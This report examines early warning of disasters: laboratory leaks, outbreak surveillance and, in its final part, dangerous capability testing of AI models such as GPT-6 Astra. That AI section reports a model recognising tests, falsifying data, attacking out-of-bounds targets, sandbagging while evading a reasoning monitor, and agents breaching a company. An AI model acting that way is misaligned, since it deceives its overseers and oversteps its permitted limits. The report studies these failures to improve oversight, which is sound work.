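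The government-funded Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine maker Merial shared a site at Pirbright in Surrey, including its drains. In July 2004 Merial wrote to the agriculture ministry, Defra, about problems with the drains, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), a partisan outlet that cites a letter obtained by Channel 4 News. Merial and the institute disagreed over who should pay for repairs. The eventual outbreak cost an estimated £200 million. If the drains had a 1% chance each year of causing such a loss, repairs would have been worth up to £2 million a year to the country. But farmers and taxpayers would bear most of the loss, so the two operators had less reason to pay for the repairs.

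In July 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a laboratory site's drainage pipes into the soil, and contractors' lorries probably carried it off the site. The Health and Safety Executive (2007) found evidence of long-term damage to the pipes. Personnel Today reported that the Executive also found no evidence that Merial had a permit system for digging around them. Spratt (2007), who led an independent review, judged the air handling and filters sound, but the alarms on that equipment could not have warned anyone about a leaking drain.

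The response was quick because the farmer's warning was credible and soon became specific. Tests confirmed the disease on 3 August and identified a strain from 1967 that survived only in laboratories. The site's operators said their first checks had found no biosecurity failures, as CIDRAP News reported, but by 7 August investigators saw a "strong probability" that the virus came from there. Officials stopped the movement of livestock, and The Beef Site's *Foot-And-Mouth's Lessons Learned* (2007) credits luck as well as professionalism. Officials then declared the disease eradicated too early. It reappeared on another farm on 12 September, less than a week later, as CIDRAP News' *UK reports another foot-and-mouth outbreak* (2007) describes. Surveillance had missed an infected farm that linked the two groups of cases.

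A plant in Lanzhou that made *Brucella* vaccines for animals used expired disinfectant, so its waste gas carried live bacteria. For several weeks in July and August 2019, the wind blew them towards a veterinary research institute and nearby homes. Checking the disinfectant's expiry date could have prevented the release. Regulators also had reason to scrutinize work with these vaccines, because 51 animal-disease workers in the same province had tested positive in 2017 in an outbreak caused by another *Brucella* vaccine.

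Symptoms of brucellosis can resemble flu and often take weeks to appear. The delay could have given doctors time to find and treat people early, but nobody outside the plant knew there was anything to look for. The first cases appeared in November at the research institute, where 181 people had tested positive by December. The authorities revoked the plant's licence, and by the end of November 2020 they had tested 68,571 people, 15% of whom were positive. Some of these people had antibodies but no symptoms, so fewer fell ill than tested positive. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues criticise considerable delays in the official response and the lack of published clinical data.

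### Blame-free reporting and public accountability

Many biosafety specialists want laboratories to encourage staff to report near misses by promising not to punish those who do. A technician who expects to lose her job over a torn glove will probably keep quiet about it. The best-known evidence comes from aviation in Denmark, where a 2001 law required air traffic controllers to report errors, kept the reports confidential and protected the controllers from punishment. The Danish air traffic service reportedly received about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The obligation to report may explain part of the increase.

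Confidentiality alone seems to do little to encourage reporting. The inspectors general of the US health and agriculture departments run confidential systems for reporting concerns about select agents, and since 2015 these have received no more than five reports a year. However, this is not a fair test of blame-free reporting, because the inspectors general also investigate violations and can seek fines.

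Critics reply that secrecy protects institutions as well as technicians. The American programme publishes national totals but does not say which laboratory had which accident, so people cannot judge the record of a laboratory near them. The campaign group Judicial Watch obtained even the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) on thefts, losses and releases through a records request. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis in a laboratory, and the university did not report it. Another campaign group discovered the infection through a records request in 2007. The government suspended the university's work with select agents, and the university later paid $1 million.

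Reports across the country then rose sharply. HHS and USDA, the two departments responsible, counted 83 reports of all kinds from February 2003 to the end of 2006. Laboratories reported 639 releases from 2004 to 2010, so at least 556 of those reports must have come from 2007 to 2010. Clearer guidance may have contributed, but the timing suggests that public exposure and penalties can also increase reporting.

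The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. A technician decides whether to tell her supervisor, and an institution decides whether to tell the government. A rule could protect the technician who reports a mistake and still punish an institution that hides one. Publishing each laboratory's number of near misses would be riskier, because a laboratory with ten reports may be more honest than one with none. The case for publishing infections and escapes is stronger, because people nearby may need to act on them. In Beijing and Lanzhou, doctors could have learned what to look for if the incidents had been disclosed earlier.

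Recent changes in American policy affect what gets reported, but they do not settle this dispute. In January 2025 the government removed three *Brucella* species from the select agent list. Hospital laboratories often handle these bacteria before identifying them, so the number of reported releases will probably fall even if laboratories are no safer. The two departments have also proposed a separate form for unexpected discoveries, such as the smallpox vials of 2014, which would apply to unregistered laboratories as well. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which can make pathogens more harmful, and called for public information on such projects. People near a laboratory would then learn what kind of research it does, but not whether it has had accidents.

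## Warning of outbreaks and biological attacks

A health authority has to watch millions of people for diseases that could appear anywhere, including some that are new to medicine, whereas a laboratory knows which microbes it keeps and which staff handle them. The authority can count patients and compare the numbers with what is normal for the time of year, or search news and informal reports for signs of unusual illness.

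### Counting patients

In most countries, doctors and laboratories must report certain diagnoses, such as measles and cholera. Because a diagnosis takes time, many health authorities also count symptoms, a method known as syndromic surveillance. Clinics across the United States, for example, report each week what share of visits were for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat.

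Statisticians use data from earlier years to estimate the normal count for each week. The system raises an alarm when the count is far above normal or, with methods such as CUSUM, when small excesses add up. Suppose a city's emergency departments usually see 200 patients with fever and cough on a Monday in January, with a standard deviation of 20, and the alarm is set at 260. A new disease that adds 30 patients will usually go unnoticed. A single case of smallpox would justify an alarm, but a doctor would first have to recognise a disease that no longer occurs naturally.

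Both kinds of count depend on people falling ill and seeking care, so infections have often spread by the time the numbers rise. *Why emerging infectious diseases are becoming more complex in the twenty-first century* adds that clinical surveillance may miss mild infections, people in remote places and people with stigmatised illnesses.

### Searching the news

Event-based surveillance is the search for reports of unusual illness, diagnosed or not. ProMED, founded in 1994, is an email list and website run by infectious-disease specialists, who check and comment on reports from readers, newspapers and officials. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) has used software to scan the world's news since the late 1990s, and analysts sort the results. The World Health Organization (WHO) leads a larger system of this kind, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS).

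These systems can detect outbreaks before governments report them. On 10 February 2003, ProMED published a reader's question about deaths in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. China reported the outbreak, later identified as SARS, to WHO the next day, about three months after it began. But most rumours of illness have a harmless explanation, so somebody must verify each one.

The analysts who run a news-scanning system also need permission to send alerts. In 2019, after managers began to require senior approval for GPHIN's alerts, the network stopped sending them for more than a year. Its analysts noticed the first reports from Wuhan at the end of 2019 and told Canadian officials, but sent no alert to subscribers abroad.

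### Google Flu Trends

American figures on flu-like illness reach the public one to two weeks late. In 2008 Google tried to remove this delay by estimating flu activity from people's searches. According to *Social media*, a review of online outbreak surveillance, Google compared 50 million common queries with past official figures, kept the 45 that matched best and combined them in a linear model.

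Google Flu Trends missed the first American wave of the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Even after Google recalibrated it, the model put the peak of the 2012–13 season three weeks late and, according to *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness*, overestimated that peak by more than 140%. One explanation is that news about flu led healthy people to search for it. Another is that the model could not distinguish flu from illnesses with similar symptoms. Some of the 50 million queries Google chose from will also follow the flu season by chance, as searches for high-school basketball do.

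Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the model's bad reputation is "probably misplaced", partly because the most cited study of its errors followed an unusually bad season. That may be fair for ordinary winters, but a warning system matters most in unusual seasons, and the model failed in two of them.

### Viruses in wastewater

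With many viruses, infected people shed viral genetic material into the sewers, often before they see a doctor and sometimes without feeling ill. A laboratory can test a sample from a treatment plant for signs of infection among the people the plant serves.

How early wastewater testing gives a warning varies greatly, even for one disease. In Oregon, researchers tested stored samples from a 2024 measles outbreak and found the virus 10 weeks before the first reported case, according to *Retrospective Analysis of Wild-Type Measles Virus in Wastewater During a Measles Outbreak*. Nobody was testing at the time, so no one was warned. The researchers also did not sequence the virus, so they can't be sure that every detection belonged to the outbreak. In Colorado, Jensen, Gidfar and colleagues (2026), in *Wastewater Surveillance for Measles Virus During a Measles Outbreak*, describe a detection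 in August 2025 about a week before two reported cases. Officials used it to urge doctors to keep recommending vaccination. In Wisconsin, a plant took a sample on 2 February 2026, the positive result came on 5 February, and a patient was reported later that day, according to *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance*.

National monitoring shows more clearly what a positive sample means. *Measles RNA detection in wastewater solids* (2026) reports measles RNA in 63 of 11,598 samples from 147 American wastewater plants. The odds of a case in the following week were about 16 times higher after a positive sample than after a negative one. If, for example, a case follows 1% of negative samples, it would follow about 14% of positive ones. An official could reasonably alert local doctors on that evidence, but not close schools.

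*Long-Term Sewage Survey of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV)* found that wastewater gave warning of flu 9 or 10 days before diagnoses in a city of a million people. In California, however, Burnor, Rane and colleagues (2026) found in *Correlations between Wastewater Concentrations of Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Viruses* that wastewater led laboratory reports of flu in three of 18 areas, lagged behind them in three and showed no clear difference in 12. For RSV, the share of positive tests at clinical laboratories rose before the wastewater signal in all nine counties studied.

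Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers date a case. *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring* points out that part of wastewater's apparent lead is only delay in clinical reporting. Burnor and colleagues removed much of that delay by dating most cases by when the laboratory took or received the specimen. A lead that comes from faster reporting is just as useful to an official as one that comes from biology. But wastewater tests also take time, including three days in the Wisconsin case, so a fair comparison would use the dates when the health department received each result.

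### Sequencing everything

An ordinary wastewater test detects only the viruses it was designed to find. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, and software searches it for anything suspicious. Researchers at the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), an American project, are particularly worried about "stealth" pathogens, such as a virus that resembles HIV but spreads faster. Millions of people might carry one before anybody fell ill, so counting patients would reveal the outbreak much too late.

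Detecting a new virus in sewage is difficult because very little of the genetic material there comes from any one virus. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sequencing data with infection rates to estimate how little. If 1% of a population caught SARS-CoV-2 in one week, they estimated, the virus would account for between 4 in 10 billion and 2 in 10 million of the fragments sequenced. They then calculated how much one site would have to spend each year to find 100 fragments of a new virus by the time the virus had infected a given share of the population.

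| Virus and method | Yearly cost to detect at 1% infected | Yearly cost to detect at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to norovirus, sequencing everything | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Similar to SARS-CoV-2, sequencing everything | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to more than $1 billion |
| Similar to SARS-CoV-2, after enrichment | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

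The ranges are wide because the underlying studies used different sewers and laboratory methods. Norovirus, a stomach bug, is cheaper to detect because infected people shed so much of it. Enrichment, which uses chemical probes to pick out about 40 known respiratory viruses before sequencing, makes detection far cheaper. But it may miss viruses the probes don't match, and the reason for sequencing everything was to find unknown viruses.

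Officials can compare the cost of earlier detection with its benefit. In a city of a million, an outbreak detected at 0.01% infected has reached 100 people, compared with 10,000 at 1%. If infections double every three days, the earlier detection gains about 20 days. In the study with the lowest costs for a virus like SARS-CoV-2, sequencing everything would cost about $1.8 million more a year to gain that time.

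Sequencing has become cheaper. The NAO put the price at under $1,000 per billion pairs of fragments, an eighth of its estimate two years before. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes CASPER, a network that covers 13 million people at 27 sites. At the NAO's price, sequencing the network's 1.2 trillion pairs would have cost about $1.2 million, not counting staff. But CASPER collected only 1,206 samples in two years, or about one every 16 days per site, and a virus that doubles every three days can grow about 40-fold in that time.

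### BioWatch

The American BioWatch programme began in 2003, two years after someone killed five people by posting letters containing anthrax. It uses air samplers on buildings and in subways and airports to look for a biological attack. Staff collect the filters and laboratories test them for a short list of pathogens, which takes up to 36 hours, according to KPBS (2015). Inhaled anthrax often takes several days to cause symptoms, so a warning after 36 hours could still give doctors time to hand out antibiotics.

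BioWatch produced 149 false alarms from 2003 to 2014, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) reports that most of them involved harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever. After one alarm in Washington in 2005, officials considered closing the National Mall. The programme calls a positive test a "BioWatch Actionable Result", but in the cases the newspaper describes, health authorities decided not to act, sometimes after hours of deliberation.

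The Department of Homeland Security objected to the term "false positives" because the samplers had detected real bacteria. Scientific American's *U.S. Bioterror Detection Program Comes Under Scrutiny* describes the detections as technically accurate but in effect false alarms, because there had been no attack. Such detections resemble the benign triggers that take up so much time in security operations centres. A more precise test for the tularemia bacterium could exclude its harmless relatives, but no test of an air filter can show whether a dangerous bacterium was released by a terrorist or came from an animal such as a rabbit.

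There have been 149 alarms and no attack, so the share of real alarms is probably below 2%. An alarm could still justify a small step, such as asking hospitals to look for a particular illness, because an attack might kill thousands. It would hardly justify giving antibiotics to a whole city.

Nobody knows how many attacks BioWatch would miss. GAO found that the department had not set the performance requirements needed to measure this. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, pointed out in 2011 that the system could help only if an attacker released a large amount of a listed pathogen where the samplers could catch it. The department wanted automatic detectors that would deliver results in about six hours. GAO replied that the benefit was uncertain because it depended on how fast officials responded, which the department did not control.

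### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations determine what a government must tell WHO when a disease might cross a border. They bind 196 states, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). A state must assess reports of an urgent event within 48 hours, using four questions in Annex 2.

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
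2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment. It must report even a single case of some diseases, such as smallpox and SARS. For a cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause, the answer to the first two questions is yes, so the state must report it even if nobody knows whether it spreads between people.

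The risk raised in the fourth question may make governments hesitate to report. A country that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and exports, while most of the benefit goes to its neighbours. The regulations therefore let WHO use informal sources such as ProMED and ask a government to verify their reports. The government must send WHO a first reply within 24 hours.

WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of experts. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated response. WHO then issues recommendations, which governments don't have to follow.

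Since 19 September 2025 WHO's director-general has also been able to declare a "pandemic emergency", the highest level of alert. An infectious disease qualifies if it already meets the conditions for an international emergency and requires rapid international action. It must also be spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing all three. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, notes that the amendments that introduced this alert give WHO no new powers over governments and took effect in most, but not all, member states. The United States rejected them.

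The new level may help if governments respond more readily to the word "pandemic" than to the older, clumsier term. It does not help before an emergency, when the evidence is weak. Some experts wanted WHO to have an intermediate level of alert for that period.

### COVID-19 from the first notice to the emergency

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A hospital doctor in Wuhan reports unusual cases of pneumonia, and local health officials learn of them |
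| 30 December | An urgent notice from Wuhan's health commission to hospitals leaks online, and ProMED publishes a report about it |
| 31 December | Wuhan announces 27 cases, and WHO staff notice both the announcement and ProMED's report |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| 3 January | China gives WHO details of 44 cases |
| 11–12 January | Chinese scientists and officials share the genome of the virus |
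| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's committee cannot agree on an emergency, and China locks down Wuhan |
| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency, with 98 known cases in 18 other countries |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |

The informal route produced a warning within about a day of the leak. Formal verification was slower because China took two days to send a reply that was due in one. Official confirmation of the most important fact, that people were infecting one another, took another 17 days. In the meantime, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease.

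Most governments did little at first. Italy announced a national lockdown 39 days after WHO declared the emergency, and Britain did so after 53. By then both countries had seen hospitals overflow in Wuhan, and Britain had seen the same in northern Italy. Taiwan started checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December, the day after ProMED's notice, and by the end of 2020 it had recorded seven deaths among 23 million people. Its response shows that the information available on 31 December was enough to start acting on, though other countries may not have been able to match its results, because Taiwan had learned from SARS and could control its borders more easily than most.

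### Whether detection or response failed

Governments that want new detection systems tend to assume that the world learned of COVID-19 too late. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, tested this by simulating how an outbreak grows until a monitoring system finds it. They summarise the model in a formula:

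expected infections at detection ≈ d × R₀^g / p

Here d is the number of detected cases needed to raise the alarm, R₀ is the average number of people each patient infects at the start, p is the chance that the system tests an infected person, and g is the delay, measured in rounds of infection. Suppose the alarm needs three cases, each patient infects 2.5 others, the system tests 5% of infected people, and the delay is two rounds. The outbreak will reach about 375 infections by the time the system raises the alarm. Doubling the share of infected people tested would reduce that to about 188, but shortening the delay by one round instead would reduce it to 150.

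The full simulation suggests that routine testing of hospital patients for new viruses would have detected the Wuhan outbreak about three days earlier, at about 2,300 infections instead of 3,400. Wastewater monitoring would have been no faster than the city's doctors. The benefit varies with the disease. For HIV/AIDS, which spreads for years before most patients become seriously ill, the estimated gain from hospital monitoring is 110 weeks.

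The Wuhan result is imprecise. When Liu and colleagues tested the model on the first detections in American states, its predictions were off by almost a week on average. But whether the gain is three days or ten, it is small compared with the 24 days between ProMED's notice and the lockdown of Wuhan.

Researchers at the University of Southampton estimated that China would have had 66% fewer Covid-19 cases by the end of February 2020 if it had acted one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had acted three weeks earlier. Even without earlier detection, a faster response to the alarm could have gained weeks. An independent panel appointed by WHO concluded that the organisation could have declared the emergency on 22 January, and called February a "lost month" because so many countries waited. In 2025, Britain's public inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented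 about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

The stronger case is therefore that the response failed, as did the verification and transmission of warnings that should have prompted it. Better sensors would have helped little against COVID-19, though they might help a great deal against a disease with a long silent period. Liu and colleagues themselves say that early detection helps only if a coordinated response follows, and that policies agreed in advance affect how fast that response comes.

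### Timing the whole chain with 7-1-7

Public health specialists proposed the 7-1-7 target in 2021 as a way to measure detection and response together. A country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its start, notify the responsible health authority within 1 day of detection, and complete seven early actions within 7 days of notification. Those actions are to:

- begin an investigation
- analyse who is at risk and how severe the disease is
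- confirm the cause in a laboratory
- treat patients and control infection in hospitals
- start protective measures in the community
- inform the public
- set up a body to coordinate the response

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

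| Step | Target | Median | Range | Events that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 6 days | 0–157 days | 54% |
| Notification | 1 day | 0 days | 0–24 days | 71% |
| All seven early actions | 7 days | 8 days | 0–72 days | 49% |
| All three steps | | | | 27% |

Only 11 of the 41 events met all three targets, even though the medians look good. Officials began at least one action within a day in 80% of events, so the usual problem was finishing the response. Countries were evidently faster with frightening diseases than with familiar ones. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, met every target. None of the 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases, such as measles, did, and their early actions took a median of 31 days.

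Officials also recorded what had delayed each step. Detection was most often delayed because health workers did not suspect the disease, notification because whoever found the outbreak failed to tell the right authority, and response because money or other resources were lacking. A new sensor would not fix any of these problems. Nigeria set up a fund that could pay for investigations immediately, and its median response time fell from six days to two.

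The countries chose which events to review and assessed their own performance, so the percentages don't show how well they usually do. Later figures from Liberia cover 134 of the 138 events recorded there between January 2024 and June 2025. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* reports medians of 6, 0 and 7 days, much like those in the earlier study. The target has since entered WHO's work programme, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. Its inclusion gives governments a reason to choose dates that make them look faster, particularly for the start of an outbreak, which is often uncertain.

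Nobody has yet shown that meeting the 7-1-7 target saves lives, and Bochner and colleagues list this as a question for further research. The target also allows the same 15 days for every disease. In that time, an outbreak that doubles every three days grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every 15 days only doubles.

By the 7-1-7 targets, Wuhan did badly on detection and response but well on notification. The earliest known patients fell ill between 8 and 11 December, so detection on 27 December took 16 to 19 days. Local officials heard the same day. It took another 24 days for the public to learn that the disease spread between people, far longer than the 7 days allowed for early actions. But 7-1-7 covers only the first response in the place where an outbreak occurs, so it would not have measured the 53 days that Britain took after WHO's declaration.

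## Tests of dangerous capabilities as advance warning

AI developers can test a model for danger before the public uses it, and even during training, whereas health authorities can count an infection only after somebody has caught it. A dangerous capability evaluation measures what a model could do, such as break into a well-defended computer system, even if it has never done so outside a test. If a capability grows at a predictable rate, these tests could give months of warning.

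### From a dangerous ability to an alarm

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) first set out the method in full. It listed nine abilities to test for, including attacking computers, deceiving people, obtaining weapons and spreading to other machines. Developers and government institutes have since turned the idea into roughly four steps.

1. Define a dangerous ability precisely enough to test it.
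2. Find easier abilities that a model acquires first.
3. Set an alarm threshold below the dangerous level.
4. Attach a response to the threshold, such as tighter security, limited access or a pause in training.

The earliest warning comes before a large training run, when the developer tests its previous models and some small experimental ones to forecast what the large model will be able to do. It then repeats the tests at regular intervals during training. If the results are bad enough, Shevlane and colleagues want it to delay or pause the run while it looks for the cause, changes the training method or settles for a weaker model. They also advise developers not to promise release dates and to have other work ready for computers that a pause would leave idle. Both make a pause less disruptive, so by the cost-loss rule it is worth pausing on weaker evidence.

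A test of a model's ability doesn't show whether anyone will use that ability for harm. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if it could cause extreme harm when misused, or when pursuing aims its developer never intended. That will produce false alarms, but the alternative is to rely on tests of a model's intentions, which they expect to be harder to build.

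OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a working example with two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has safeguards against severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. Reaching High therefore serves as an early warning for Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

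### Sharing precursor abilities

Two levels leave a wide gap. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), from Apollo Research, proposes finer steps based on precursor abilities, which it defines as skills without which a dangerous action would be impossible. For example, a thief who can't get into a building can't empty its vault, so getting in is a precursor. Researchers would order these skills from basic ones to those just short of the danger level.

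Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) asks developers to report each precursor as soon as they find it, before releasing the model. The reports would go to government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which would alert their counterparts abroad. The closer a precursor is to the danger level, the more tightly the institutes would guard the information.

A precursor of this kind is better at ruling danger out than at predicting it. If the skill is indispensable, a model without it can't do the dangerous thing, but many models with it will never be able to do it either. An institute that treated every precursor as an emergency would soon have too many false alarms, as security operations centres do. Shevlane and colleagues also point out that a human accomplice or another AI system can supply a skill that the model lacks, so the absence of a precursor doesn't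 fully rule out danger.

They also worry that early sharing could lead a developer that learns of a rival's progress to rush out its own model and spend less time on safety. They suggest that developers tell one another about dangerous abilities only when a model passes a high threshold. Apollo Research's plan avoids some of this risk by sending the reports to governments, which seems better, provided the institutes can keep them confidential. Software flaws get harder to keep secret as more organisations learn of them, and the same is probably true of news about a powerful model.

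### Where to set the alarm

Suppose an ability doubles every 4 months and a developer needs 6 months to build its safeguards. In that time the ability doubles one and a half times, which makes it about 2.8 times greater. The alarm must therefore sound when the ability is at 1/2.8, or about 35%, of the danger level. In general,

alarm level = danger level × 2^(−r/d),

where r is the response time and d is the doubling time. Gaps between tests count as well. If the developer tests only every 2 months, the ability can grow for almost that long before anyone notices, so r becomes 8 months and the alarm level falls to 25%.

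The doubling time of AI cyber ability is hard to estimate. AISI measures this ability by time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster trend.

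The table shows how much this matters to a developer that needs 6 months' warning. The last column applies if the developer set its alarm in November 2025, at 59% of the danger level, and never moved it.

| Doubling time | Alarm level that gives 6 months | Lead time if the alarm stays at 59% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 59% | 6 months |
| 4.7 months | 41% | 3.5 months |
| 4 months | 35% | 3 months |
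| 3 months | 25% | 2.3 months |

The tests are also running out of tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software work, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the danger level were a 40-hour task, an alarm set at 35% of that level would be at 14 hours, which METR could still measure. If it were a 100-hour task, the alarm would be at 35 hours, and nobody could say with confidence when a model had passed it.

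METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the correction of a mistake that lowered time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. With a 4-month doubling time, an error of that size shifts the date of a warning by about 1.3 months, which a developer could allow for. Abilities that don't grow smoothly are much harder to allow for. Some appear only in larger models, so tests on smaller ones give no warning of them.

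### The warning about GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for the first time, to a model called GPT-6 Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| February | It releases the first model that it treats as High in cybersecurity |
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical, and pauses internal Astra work that does not meet new security rules |
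| 18 August | Many Astra workloads are still paused, and its largest planned training run is on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run under stricter requirements |
| 1 September | It designates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | It releases Astra, with the most advanced cyber abilities reserved for a small group of testers |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, after a few days of tests. By not waiting for certainty, OpenAI saved lead time but risked a false alarm.

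The evidence for the later designation is strong but uneven. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a web browser and an operating system, supervising without offering any ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra took 29 hours to break a version of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections, another 12 hours to break the official release, and less than 12 hours to break the operating system.

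In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems without saying how many, so designating Astra as Critical was partly a matter of judgement, though I think it was sensible as a warning. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, disputes several of OpenAI's reassuring claims about Astra but mostly accepts that it is Critical.

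Lead time depended on who needed the warning. OpenAI's staff were already working with Astra when the warning came, so they had almost no lead time. The public had 27 days before the release. Organisations that must defend themselves against criminals may have longer, because criminals who can't access Astra's restricted abilities have to wait for a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download. AISI found that one open-weight model trailed the leading models by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. If the gap holds, a freely available equivalent of Astra would appear between January and April 2027. That would leave little time for the 45% of IT service providers in ENISA's survey that took more than three months to install critical updates.

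One could also date the warning from February, when OpenAI first treated a model as High, six months before the August alarm. The safeguards in the example above took about that long. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its protection against misuse with each new model. But in August it still had to stop a significant amount of internal work because the computing environments did not meet the new standard. It had evidently prepared less well for danger during development than for danger after release.

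It is hard to tell how much the warning from the Astra tests contributed to OpenAI's decision to slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the test results as a reason together with a breach in July, when agents based on another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The tests clearly led to some narrower measures. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored every use of Astra with software tools, including uses outside training and testing. It also held Astra to its strictest security rules and limited access to the model's advanced cyber abilities.

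OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards in the released model can misclassify legitimate work as an attack. They can also stop long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Outside researchers would need to know how often this happens to judge whether the company set the safeguards at a reasonable level.

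### What the tests can miss

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, is the most awkward problem. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage. The system card reports that the model's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, up from 28% for GPT-5.5, and in 51% at the highest setting. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which had three days to test a model that often recognised it was in a test, does not regard such low rates as substantial evidence either way.

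A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look more dangerous than it is. AISI put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises. When its instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and if it attacked only for that reason, the test exaggerates the danger. However, AISI notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models had described real surroundings as simulated before they overstepped their limits, so a model's belief that it is in a test is little assurance that it would behave better outside one.

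Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is the worst case for a capability threshold. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a program that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same program caught nearly all of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on purpose. These results don't suggest that Astra underperforms without instructions. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did, which removes one reason for trusting a low score.

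A low score can also mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability (incomplete elicitation). Months after OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared, researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its results. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task so that it can compare models over time, and says that this understates their ability. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its longer simulated attacks, and expects that models would still improve with more. A well-funded attacker need not keep to these limits. If a test brings out only 70% of a model's ability, the 35% alarm has to be triggered at a measured level of about 25%.

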